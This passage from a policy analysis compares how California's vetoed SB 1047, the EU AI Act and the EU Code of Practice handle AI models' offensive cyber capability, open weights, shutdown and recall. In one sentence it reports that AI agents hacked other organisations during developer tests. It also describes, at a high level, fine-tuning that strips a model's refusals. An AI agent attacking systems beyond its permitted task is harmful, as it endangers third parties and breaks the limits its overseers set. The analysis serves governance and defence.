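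Before training a covered model, developers had to protect its weights from theft, make sure they could shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing how they would test for critical harms. They also had to publish the protocol, with redactions. Before release, they had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, record the tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place.

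If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained after these steps, the developer could not release the model. Earlier drafts had told developers to "refrain" from releasing dangerous models. The Assembly committee thought that word might only require developers to try their best not to release them, so it substituted a plain prohibition. The prohibition applied to both closed and open-weight models. But risk depends partly on how a model is distributed, so a model that was lawful to offer through a monitored API might have been unlawful to release for download.

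The bill set no numerical threshold for an unreasonable risk. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* defines it as a risk that a reasonable person would not find reasonable, which is circular but familiar from negligence law. Courts in negligence cases can weigh the danger of an activity against its usefulness and the cost of precautions, so a developer could have argued that its model helped defenders more than it helped attackers. A court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could also compare the quality of its safety protocol with that of protocols for comparable models, a kind of comparison that Williams and colleagues later criticised.

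The bill let developers assess their own models and release them without official approval, with yearly outside audits from 2026. California's attorney general could sue developers for violations, seeking damages and a court order to stop the violation. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could also seek penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or up to 30% for repeat violations. Earlier drafts had expressly allowed a court to order the deletion of a model. The August amendments removed that wording and left the ordinary rules for court orders, a bar that Calvin called "high but reachable when truly necessary".

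NTIA had wanted the government to collect evidence before restricting anything. SB 1047 would have required developers to collect the evidence themselves and to hold back a model if the results were bad enough.

### Modified copies

The bill assigned responsibility for a modified model based on the size of the modification. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, created a new covered model and became its developer. Anyone who did less had no duties, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care that their modified copies did not cause critical harm.

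The Assembly committee doubted that developers could guarantee safety across the range of fine-tuning for which they would be responsible, writing, "It is not clear that this is possible." The threshold was nearly a third of the computing power used in the original training, but much smaller amounts of fine-tuning can change how a model behaves. The committee compared a leaked and possibly unreliable figure for GPT-4's training data, 13 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with the roughly 200,000 tokens at which OpenAI said fine-tuning starts to have an effect, a ratio of about 65 million to one. Its remedy was to let a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

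Wiener added the $10 million minimum in August to protect people who build on open models. It meant that small projects would never bring them under the law, but it did not reduce the original developer's responsibility.

The final text also seems to have introduced a drafting error. It listed a fine-tuned copy as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, a condition that was not in the June draft. Read literally, this left out the cheap modifications that the sponsors said they meant to include. A developer could have used the error as a defence, but it might not have worked. The bill separately required developers to test for the risks of modification, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, and the original model could itself have materially enabled an attack by a modified copy.

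### The shutdown duty after release

The shutdown duty alarmed open-source developers more than almost anything else in the bill. The first version defined a full shutdown as stopping all copies and derivatives of a model on every computer in the "custody, control, or possession of a person". Since "a person" could be anyone, the bill seemed to require developers to be able to remotely shut down copies that others had already downloaded.

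In June, the Assembly committee excluded derivatives outside the developer's control from the shutdown requirement and clarified that developers could build the shutdown into the hardware that runs a model rather than into the model itself. The final text went slightly further, limiting the requirement to training runs and to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that published its weights would still have needed a way to shut down the copies on its own servers, but not anyone else's copies.

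Cloud companies had a related duty to be able to shut down a customer's models, but only if the customer was using enough computing power to train a covered model. Someone running a downloaded copy on a few rented machines would have used far less than that.

The shutdown duty therefore did not prevent open release. The ban on unreasonable risk might still have done so. Nobody can recall weights once they are published, which was relevant to whether the risk of publishing them was reasonable.

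### A worked example: an attack on water utilities

Suppose SB 1047 had become law, and in 2026 a company trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost of $150 million and publishes the weights. A criminal group spends $40,000 fine-tuning a copy to remove its refusals and improve its knowledge of industrial control systems. The group then follows the copy's step-by-step attack instructions to disable pumps and treatment equipment at 30 Californian water utilities. Nobody dies, but repairs, emergency supplies and other losses come to $20 million per utility, or $600 million in total.

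1. The original is a covered model, because it passes both the threshold for operations and the threshold for cost.
2. The company is still the responsible developer. The group spent far less than $10 million, so it did not become the developer of a new model. (The company could try to exploit the drafting error described above.)
3. The utilities are critical infrastructure, since losing them would have a debilitating effect on public health.
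4. The damage is over $500 million, so the lack of casualties does not matter.
5. The copy gave precise instructions. It did not need to carry out the attack itself.
6. Whether the model materially enabled the attack depends on what the group could have done without it. If the group had already tried with ordinary hacking tools and failed, the answer is probably yes.
7. The exclusion for public information does not apply if an ordinary person could not reasonably have found the instructions elsewhere.

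The attack is therefore a critical harm, but the company has not necessarily broken the law. The attorney general would need to show that the company failed to take reasonable care or released the model despite an unreasonable risk. The company's defense would be weak if it had tested only the original model, with its refusals intact, because the bill required it to consider modifications. Its defense would be much stronger if it had hired experts to fine-tune the model for hacking and they had failed to make it dangerous.

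The penalty for a first violation could be up to $15 million, a tenth of the computing cost. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be much larger. The company would have no duty to shut down the group's copy.

Now suppose the damage is $400 million. The cyber clause no longer covers the attack, and neither does the clause on autonomous crime, which has the same threshold. The attorney general could try the catch-all for harms of comparable severity, though a court might be reluctant to let it override a specific figure. But the company's duty concerned the risk at the time of release, not the damage from one attack. At the same damage per utility, an attack on 38 utilities instead of 30 would have passed $500 million. If the company should have foreseen an attack on that scale, the release might still have been illegal, and the penalties applied to any violation that damaged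 property.

If the damage is $600 million but the victim is a video-game company, the cyber clause again does not apply, because a game company is unlikely to be critical infrastructure. The clause on autonomous crime doesn't apply either, since people directed the attack. It might have applied if the modified copy had picked the target and broken in with little supervision.

Finally, suppose the same instructions were already on a website that an ordinary person could reasonably find. The exclusion would then keep the harm from counting under the bill, even though the damage to all 30 utilities was the same. If only a control-systems engineer could have pieced the instructions together from specialist manuals, the harm would still count.

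### The evidence on cyber harm

The sponsors accepted that no existing model could cause harm on this scale. In a Q&A, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, they called the harms in the bill "extreme capabilities that models currently do not possess" and said models might acquire them within a couple of years. Wiener told the Senate Judiciary Committee much the same, saying that tests by developers and independent auditors showed "warning signs" that substantially larger models might be dangerous.

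The Center for AI Safety gave the committee examples of such signs, citing demonstrations of AI agents that wrote code and took hundreds of actions without human oversight. It also cited a statement by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that it was no longer obvious that models more capable than GPT-4 would be unable to cause catastrophic harm. Both examples are relevant to hacking, but neither measures hacking ability. The analysis also quoted public warnings about human extinction and supportive statements from the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. These show that prominent experts were worried, but they provide little evidence about cyberattacks in particular.

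Neither committee's analysis cites an experiment on hacking ability, though at least one, the website study by Fang and colleagues, was already available. That study would have strengthened the case that hacking ability was growing with each generation of models, but it would not have shown that a model could cause $500 million of damage to infrastructure. The Assembly committee thought GPT-4 could "possibly" cause a critical harm but was unlikely to.

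The imbalance between cyber and biological evidence is clearest in Wiener's (2024) reply to a critic in Congress, *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*. Wiener listed "massive cyberattacks" that shut down the electric grid or the banking system among the dangers the bill addressed. To support the bill, he cited press reports about biological weapons, a biologist's prediction that AI would soon be able to create new pathogens, and statements about CBRN risks from OpenAI, Anthropic and a federal standards agency. He gave no comparable evidence for the attack on the grid.

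Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, criticized SB 1047 in a letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats (2024). She argued that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models and that no standard tests yet existed to show whether a model could cause a critical harm. She cited Kapoor and colleagues and NTIA's week-old advice against restricting open weights.

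Lofgren was right about the state of the tests. NTIA's advice supported her position less strongly, because NTIA had studied existing models, whereas SB 1047 would have applied to models trained with about ten times as much computing power. The bill also would have required developers to find out whether those models were dangerous, rather than presuming that they were. That is a reasonable response to missing evidence, but it leaves open what a developer should do when the tests are too crude to give a clear answer.

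### Objections from open-model developers and researchers

Lofgren also warned that companies would stop releasing open models if the law held them liable for misuse by others, and that nobody would build a product on a model that its developer could switch off. Fei-Fei Li, a leading AI researcher at Stanford, similarly objected to the "kill switch". CalChamber (2024), the newsletter of the California Chamber of Commerce, quoted her as saying that restrictions on open-source development would be a "death knell" for academic AI, because students learn by studying open-weight models.

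Wiener replied to Lofgren that a developer was no longer responsible for shutting down a model once it had been open-sourced. He was right on this point, and the June amendments had already dealt with most of the problem. He didn't answer her argument about liability for misuse.

Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which develop or host open software and models, made that argument more forcefully. They compared an open model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They said developers could not control what users did with open models without seriously harming users' privacy. They also objected that "reasonable assurance", the bill's safety standard at the time, was too vague, and that developers could not be expected to say in advance which test results would prove every modified copy safe.

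The ransom note is a poor comparison because typing one does not involve precise instructions for attacking infrastructure, and a word processor adds nothing that a pen could not. But the organisations were right that a developer has no control over a model running on someone else's computer.

A week after their letter, Wiener announced amendments that addressed some of these complaints. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and had developers record their tests before release instead of specifying them before training. They also dropped a proposed state regulator, the Frontier Model Division, and enlarged the board that would oversee the rules. The board already had a seat for the open-source community, and the amendments added one for an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

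The duty to guard against harm from modified copies remained. The sponsors answered that ordinary negligence law already required everyone to take reasonable care, and that a developer could publish any model after testing it and reasonably concluding that it lacked highly hazardous capabilities. This is a good answer for models that are bad at hacking. But users can easily remove most safeguards from open weights, so the developer of a model that is good at hacking would have had few options beyond keeping the weights private or removing the hacking ability, if that were possible without ruining the model's ability to program. The bill would therefore probably have acted as a ban on open release for covered models that could seriously threaten infrastructure once modified, and left other open models alone.

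Critics thought developers would be more cautious than that. The California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that liability should rest with the person who intended the harm, since a developer could not foresee or block every misuse. Rob Sherman of Meta, then the best-known developer of open-weight models, warned in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and weaken America's lead in AI. Opponents added in the R Street Institute's *Coalition letter on California bill SB 1047* that less access to open models could set back AI safety research.

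These fears were plausible because "unreasonable risk" was vague and the possible damages were large. But they were predictions about how company lawyers would react, and they were never tested because the bill was vetoed.

### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected to the way the bill chose which models to regulate. He did not dispute that AI could cause catastrophic harm. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and accepted that California might need its own law if Congress did nothing. He did not mention open-weight models or the $500 million threshold.

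His main objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous", so the law could give the public a false sense of security. This applies well to hacking, where a small model trained on exploits might be more useful to an attacker than a large general one. But it is a better reason to cover more models than to cover none.

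Newsom also objected that the bill ignored whether a developer deployed a system in a high-risk setting or used it for critical decisions or with sensitive data. These factors would matter for a model that helps run a hospital, but they matter much less for cyberattacks, because the attacker chooses where to use the model. A general-purpose chatbot with no connection to any water utility could still help someone attack one.

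His third reason was that rules should be based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do. He pointed to work by the US AI Safety Institute and to his own administration's studies of AI threats to California's critical infrastructure. The evidence for the cyber clause was thin, as Lofgren had said. But Newsom was only half right to describe the bill as choosing size over actual risk. Size determined which developers had to test their models, but whether they could release them depended on the test results and the safeguards.

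Wiener said the veto left companies building a powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. Newsom then convened a group of experts to propose a framework for the most advanced models, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The group published its final report in June 2025. In a legislative analysis of Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53*, his office said the experts had found growing evidence of severe risks, and gave "AI-enabled hacking" as one example.

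## Offensive cyber capability in the EU AI Act

The European Union already had a binding law on the most capable AI models when Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), or Regulation 2024/1689, had entered into force that August. Its duties for developers of these models began in August 2025, and the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce them since August 2026. The Act lets the Commission make a developer withdraw a model from the EU market, and the risk of cyberattack alone could probably justify that. However, the Act mentions offensive hacking only in its preamble, and the negotiators who added the mention do not appear to have cited any evidence.

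### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

The strictest rules apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a model with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, should normally count as general-purpose.

Article 3(65), which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* reproduces, defines systemic risk as a risk that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI ...", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the value chain, meaning the businesses that build on a model and the people who use their products. The market impact must result from the models' reach or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.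 High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

*Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, an early academic analysis of the deal, called these definitions "tautologically structured". The Act defines systemic risks as those arising from high-impact capabilities, and high-impact capabilities as whatever the most advanced models can do. Neither definition sets a level of hacking ability.

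In practice, training compute determines how most models are classified. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's *Article 51* page. This threshold is a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and SB 1047, and is low enough to include the most advanced models of 2024.

A provider (the company that puts a model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model passing the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider can then argue that its model is an exception. Commission guidelines from July 2025, summarised in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), require it to base this argument on what the model can do. Poor results on hacking tests would help, but the provider would also have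 to address every other systemic risk.

The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The model's capabilities or impact must be equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII lists what the Commission has to consider:

- the number of parameters, the training data and the computing used in training
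- the kinds of input and output the model handles, such as text or images
- benchmark results, including the model's autonomy, its scalability and the tools it can use
- the number of business users and registered end users

Annex XIII of the EU AI Act does not list hacking ability among its criteria for deciding whether a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk, though a test of hacking ability could count as a benchmark. The criteria on autonomy and access to tools are also relevant, since GPT-4 needed a browser and a command line to break into websites in experiments by Fang and colleagues. The criteria that count registered users work poorly for open-weight models, because people who download weights often have no reason to register with the developer.

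### Is computing power a good measure of hacking ability?

Negotiators considered thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁶ operations, according to *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*. The article argued that any such figure would "decay over time", because small models trained on more and better data were already outperforming larger ones. The problem may be worse for hacking than for general ability. A small model trained mainly on exploits, for example, could stay below the threshold. An attacker can also get more out of a model by giving it better tools. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that some models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks.

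The Act treats its computing-power threshold as only a starting point. Recital 111 describes computing power as "one of the relevant approximations" of capability and says that benchmarks should supplement it. The threshold can also be applied earlier than any hacking test, because developers plan their computing before they train a model and can notify the European Commission before there is anything to test. Recital 112 says that early notice is especially important for models that providers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to ensure after release.

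This is a good defence of the threshold as a way of deciding who must run tests. It is less convincing for a small model that specialises in hacking, since the Commission would have to designate it. The *General FAQ* says that a model fine-tuned for one task can still be general-purpose, but a model that only writes exploits might not be. The Act also does not make clear whether a model that matches the most advanced models only at hacking has "equivalent" capabilities.

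Tying systemic risk to the state of the art creates another difficulty. The Commission must update the threshold as technology improves. Agence Europe's *AI Act Member States give green light to political agreement* reported that France, which thought 10²⁵ was too low, dropped its resistance to the Act after obtaining regular updates. Raising the threshold would keep the rules focused on leading models, but a model that can break into a hospital's network does not lose that ability when a better model appears. It becomes less dangerous only if defenders have improved or if attackers would have used the better model anyway. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in July 2026, after the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) had amended other parts of the Act.

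### Recital 110

The EU AI Act's reference to offensive cyber capability is in Recital 110, one of the numbered recitals that explain the law's purpose and precede the articles containing its rules. Recital 110 lists risks that "international approaches" had identified, including "offensive cyber capabilities" such as the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities. It separately mentions disruption of critical sectors and models that interfere with critical infrastructure. It adds that systemic risk depends partly on how a provider releases a model and on whether users can remove its guardrails, both of which matter a great deal for open weights. Unlike SB 1047, it sets no minimum amount of damage.

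The EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a law's preamble, which contains its recitals, has no binding legal force and cannot justify departing from the law's provisions. Courts use recitals to interpret unclear wording, so Recital 110 could help the Commission argue that "systemic risk" includes hacking. But it could not create powers for the Commission or duties for providers that the articles don't contain.

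"Public security" in Article 3(65), which defines systemic risk, is broad enough to cover an attack on a power grid. The requirement that a risk be "specific" to high-impact capabilities is more of an obstacle to including cyberattacks. OpenAI had listed cybersecurity among the risks of GPT-4, but *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* notes that most risks on OpenAI's list had already appeared in smaller models, and raises the question of whether the definition would exclude them. On a strict reading, phishing emails might not count, since much weaker models can write them. Exploiting known flaws without human help would have counted in early 2024, when GPT-4 was the only model in the tests by Fang and colleagues that could do it.

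The word "specific" thus serves partly as a marginal-risk test, but the comparison is with less capable models rather than with everything attackers already have. The availability of a free tool such as Metasploit would not obviously affect whether a risk counts as specific.

### How hacking came to be listed

The Commission's original 2021 proposal required little of model developers beyond cooperation with the companies that used their models. In June 2023, as *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* recounts, the European Parliament proposed that developers find and reduce their models' dangers to people's safety and rights, the environment and democratic government. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states, set out its own compromise that November in *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The compromise put the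 threshold at 10²⁶ operations and included risks to "national security" in its definition of systemic risk. Its proposed articles on general-purpose models did not mention offensive hacking.

The EU institutions reached a political deal in December 2023. By 21 January 2024, the draft text had a recital on systemic risk that named offensive cyber capabilities. Schoenherr's *AI Act draft status 21 January 2024* (2024), a law firm's copy of the draft, labels the origin of this recital "GSC" (General Secretariat of the Council), while other passages are labelled as coming from the Commission or the Parliament. According to the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), negotiators spent January aligning the recitals with the agreed articles. The cyber reference therefore looks like part of the technical drafting around the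 final deal rather than something a government or party had fought for.

The wording almost certainly came from the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*, a voluntary code that the G7 countries issued in October 2023. The code lists risks to which developers should "devote attention", a phrase that also appeared in the January draft of the recital. Both texts list many of the same risks in the same order, from chemical and biological weapons through hacking and self-replication to a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city". The code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". The recital rearranges this phrase and omits "which", so the Act refers to "the ways in vulnerability discovery".

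Recital 110 also leaves out the G7 code's reminder to developers that hacking skills can help defenders as well as attackers, so there might be good reasons to build them into a model. The value of such models to defenders was one of the main arguments against restriction in NTIA's review.

This record contains no evidence for the cyber reference. The Council's two notes explain the rules for general-purpose models without citing any test of hacking ability, attack or intelligence assessment, and the G7 code cites none either. Timing may be part of the reason, as the British intelligence assessment and the experiments by Fang and colleagues came out only in 2024. But hacking also does not seem to have been much of an issue in the talks. The last disagreements over general-purpose models concerned copyright and France's complaint about the threshold, according to Open Future's *Compromise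 text approved by the Member States* (2024). The later *General FAQ* drew on Recital 110 for its examples of systemic risk and listed chemical and biological weapons, loss of control, discrimination and disinformation, but left out hacking.

### The open-source exemption

Providers of general-purpose models must normally prepare technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. Article 53(2) exempts providers that release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. These providers still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

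The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk. It is based on the idea that an open release already gives outsiders much of the information that the documentation would contain, but that information does not prevent misuse. The recital in Schoenherr's copy of the draft states that openness is not "a sufficient reason" to excuse models with systemic risk from their obligations. The *General FAQ* weighs the loss of safeguards against the benefits of open release, including safety research, and calls the balance between them "an important but difficult question".

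Under these rules, the provider of an open model that is above the threshold or designated by the Commission has to assess how the model might help attackers. Providers of other open models still have to explain their approach to copyright, but they have no duty to find out whether their models can hack.

### Two duties that both concern cybersecurity

Article 55 gives providers of models with systemic risk four further duties:

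1. They must evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. The European Commission's *Recital 114* wants this done in particular before the model first goes on the market.
2. They must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", in the words of Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, whether the risks come from the model's development, its release or its use.
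3. They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
4. They must give the model and its physical infrastructure adequate cybersecurity protection.

Only the fourth duty mentions cybersecurity, and it is mainly about protecting the model from attackers. The European Commission's *Recital 115* lists leaks, theft, unauthorised releases and the circumvention of safety measures as threats to guard against, and suggests securing the weights and servers. A company could do all of this and still sell a model that helps criminals attack hospitals. Limiting such attacks falls under the second duty, which does not mention hacking and relies on the broad definition of systemic risk.

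The two duties differ most clearly for open-weight models. Once a provider has published the weights, it has little reason to guard them against theft, but its duty to mitigate attacks becomes harder to meet. The *General FAQ* therefore warns that providers may need to assess and mitigate systemic risks before an open release.

Unlike SB 1047, Article 55 does not prohibit releases that pose an unreasonable risk, and it does not specify how much risk may remain after mitigation. If a model is very good at hacking and no safeguard survives fine-tuning, keeping the weights private may be the only mitigation that works. It is uncertain whether Article 55 requires this. The Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, is more detailed.

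### Restriction, withdrawal and recall

The power to limit distribution is in Article 93. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission may request three kinds of measure "where necessary and appropriate":

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of all providers
- mitigation of a systemic risk, if a formal evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about it
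- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it

A provider that ignores such a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Only the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models (Orrick, 2024), so national regulators cannot make these requests.

Read literally, the Act requires serious and substantiated concern for mitigation but not for recall. This would make it easier for the Commission to remove a model than to ask for better safeguards, which legislators are unlikely to have intended. EU law also requires official measures to be proportionate, and a recall is the most drastic measure on the list. The Commission would therefore be taking a considerable legal risk if it recalled a model over hacking concerns without first evaluating it. It can test the model itself or appoint independent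 experts to do so.

The AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests anything. If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers to mitigate the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the case. A recital reproduced by Springlex gives providers the procedural rights in the EU's product-safety enforcement rules, under which authorities must state their reasons and normally hear the company first.

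These steps are sensible for a closed model, because the provider can switch it off in Europe at the end of the process and stop the harm from growing. They are much less suitable for published weights. At the rate users were downloading OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a two-month dialogue would allow another six million downloads. A recall could then remove the official copies, and law-abiding European companies would probably stop using theirs, but criminals would not. The recall also would not bind anyone running the model outside the EU, who could still attack European systems from there.

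The Act defines recall for AI systems, the products built on models, but doesn't explain what recalling a model would involve. Recalling a system means getting it back from users, taking it out of service or disabling it. A provider of open weights can't do any of these to a copy on someone else's computer.

### Could cyber risk be enough by itself?

Under the EU AI Act, a model's hacking ability can be enough to establish systemic risk, even if the model poses no other danger. Recital 110 lists hacking separately from biological weapons, and one risk that meets the definition in Article 3(65) is enough. If a company published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the Act would presume systemic risk because of the amount of computation. The Commission's experts might then find that the model could break into a simulated company network without help, which no earlier open-weight model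 could do. This danger would be specific to advanced models and threaten public security, and the test results would substantiate the concern. The Commission would not have to predict $500 million of damage, as California would have had to.

If the experts had found only that the model wrote persuasive phishing emails, the case would probably fail, because weaker models can do the same.

Even in the stronger case, the company could dispute that a recall was necessary and appropriate by arguing that the weights had already spread, that a foreign rival was about to publish an equally capable model, or that European security teams were using the company's model to find flaws. Accepting the first argument would reward the company for releasing the model quickly, but the argument is largely true. The power is therefore most useful against open-weight models before their weights are public.

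A staged release like that of GLM-5.3, with an API before the weights, would give the Commission that opportunity. If a provider did this in Europe, the model would already be on the market, so the Commission could ask the provider to keep the API and hold back the download. It is less clear that the Commission could stop a provider that planned to publish the weights on the first day. The Act excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, although the *General FAQ* says that many duties, including the assessment of systemic risk, begin during development. The provider would have had to notify the Commission by the day of release, but would not have needed its approval.

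## The EU Code of Practice on cyber offence and its enforcement

The AI Act does not specify how much systemic risk may remain when a company releases a model. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, gives companies a procedure for deciding this. Signatories promise to assess whether their models could enable serious cyberattacks, and to hold back any model for which that risk is unacceptable, even if it poses no other danger. However, each company largely decides for itself what is acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission's most prominent enforcement work has instead concerned AI agents that hacked other organisations during their developers' tests.

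### What signing means

Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months writing the Code. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is one vice-chair's unofficial copy of the final text.

Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, companies can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, with less paperwork and more legal certainty than with other methods. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

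The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. If a signatory ignored its commitments under the Code, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act itself, though the signatory would have a hard time defending itself.

The safety and security chapter, which contains the cyber duties, applies only to models with systemic risk. Its chairs and vice-chairs wrote it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. In a statement published with the Code, they warned that the Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Among other remedies, they suggested that the Commission enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities.

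That would spare many companies pointless work, but it might also excuse the developer of an open-weight model that matches a closed model's hacking ability six months later, even if no other downloadable hacking tool is more dangerous.

### Four risks, and the words on cyber offence

Every signatory must assess four "specified systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Signatories must assess these four even if they consider them unlikely, and they must also look for other risks.

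The Code defines cyber offence as risks from "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks, including on critical systems", such as critical infrastructure. A model can contribute to this risk by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" or by "significantly increasing the potential impact achieved in offensive cyber operations", for example through "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use, and attack scaling".

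The Code's cyber offence category is broader than SB 1047's cyber clause. It sets no minimum amount of damage, and critical infrastructure is only one example of a target, so a sophisticated attack on thousands of retailers could count. It also covers a model that helps with one part of an attack without giving precise instructions for the whole. Because the attack has to be sophisticated as well as large, an ordinary phishing email would probably not count, but a model that let one amateur run a complicated campaign against thousands of companies probably would.

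The word "significantly" implies a comparison with what attackers could do before, which makes the definition partly a test of marginal risk. But the Code does not specify how large a change must be to count as significant, or whether the comparison should include other models. It suggests that companies study the capabilities of competing models when gathering information about a risk, so a developer could argue that its model adds little to what is already available.

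The Code went through three drafts before the final version, and according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters "seesawed" over which risks to include. The third draft kept cyber offence on the core list but moved infringements of fundamental rights, which earlier drafts had also listed, to a second category that companies had to address only if they found such a risk. The drafters reasoned that a general-purpose model has many uses its developer cannot foresee, so the businesses that build products on it should be responsible. This argument is weaker for hacking, where the person using the model may be the attacker.

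The final Code also describes cyber offence in more detail than the Act. Recital 110 of the Act refers to the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities and to operational use. The Code adds the scaling of attacks and two tests for cyber offence, easier access and greater impact. It applies almost the same tests to chemical and biological weapons, so at least in its text, the Code treats cyber offence as seriously as those weapons.

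### From an attack scenario to a release decision

Before publishing the weights of a new model that is good at finding software flaws, a signatory would have to take the following steps for cyber offence.

1. Describe how the harm could happen. One scenario might be a criminal gang with no expert hackers that uses a modified copy of the model to break into hospital networks and encrypt patient records.
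2. Gather information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks, forecasts and interviews with experts.
3. Test the model. The company might use a cyber range, a simulated network in which testers see whether a model can carry out a whole attack. It must give the model at least the tools and training that the gang in the scenario could provide.
4. Estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. The estimate can be a number, a range or a word such as "moderate".
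5. Compare the results with risk tiers that the company has defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and the model must not have reached at least one of them. The lowest might be exploiting known flaws, and the highest might be taking over a well-defended network without human help.
6. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin for errors in the tests and for safeguards that might fail. If it is not, the company must add safeguards and repeat the assessment, and must not release the model in the meantime.

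The Code requires a company's tests to match what attackers could do, so the company cannot rely on a model's refusals if attackers could remove them. The Code names fine-tuning as one method of bringing out a model's full ability. It also suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most tests, and normally requires qualified outsiders to test the model as well. A company that searched early for such testers and found none is excused, but must allow for the extra uncertainty. These rules would have prevented the company in the Californian water example from testing only the original model with its safeguards intact, a mistake that would have weakened its defence.

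A company that finds an unacceptable risk has to restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", or not put it on the market. It must find each individual risk acceptable as well as the overall risk, so cyber risk can stop a release even if the risk from biological weapons is acceptable.

Step 5 is the weak point because the Code does not set the tiers, so two companies could test equally capable models and reach opposite decisions. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the chapter's requirements go "far beyond current industry practices", but that describes the procedure, which a company can follow and still choose a lenient limit.

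The AI Office can at least see where a company has set its tiers. Signatories must give it the framework that explains their tiers and a report on each model by the time of release. The report must justify the decision to proceed and describe the conditions under which the justification would fail. Signatories must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their existing models have reached.

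In 2024, NTIA wanted a similar system, with indicators, thresholds and responses set in advance, but it expected the government to choose them. It also wanted significant evidence of risk before it would support a restriction, whereas the Code invokes the precautionary principle where the science does not yet allow a complete assessment.

### What open-weight developers can do after release

The Code requires safeguards that suit how a company distributes its model and that can withstand attempts to remove them. Its examples include filtering training data, monitoring users' prompts and the model's answers, and training the model to refuse certain requests. A company can also give access in stages, for instance by "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially".

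Many of these duties continue after release, when the developer of an open-weight model has much less control.

| Duty or safeguard | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat tests when new attack methods appear | Possible | Possible, on the developer's own copy |
| Look for misuse | Possible through user accounts and logs | Limited to outside evidence, such as malware, online forums and reports from victims |
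| Filter requests and answers | Possible for all users | Possible only on the developer's own service |
| Train the model to refuse more requests | Possible, and the developer can replace the old version | The developer can publish a new version, but the old one keeps working |
| Narrow access again | Possible | Not possible for copies that people have downloaded |
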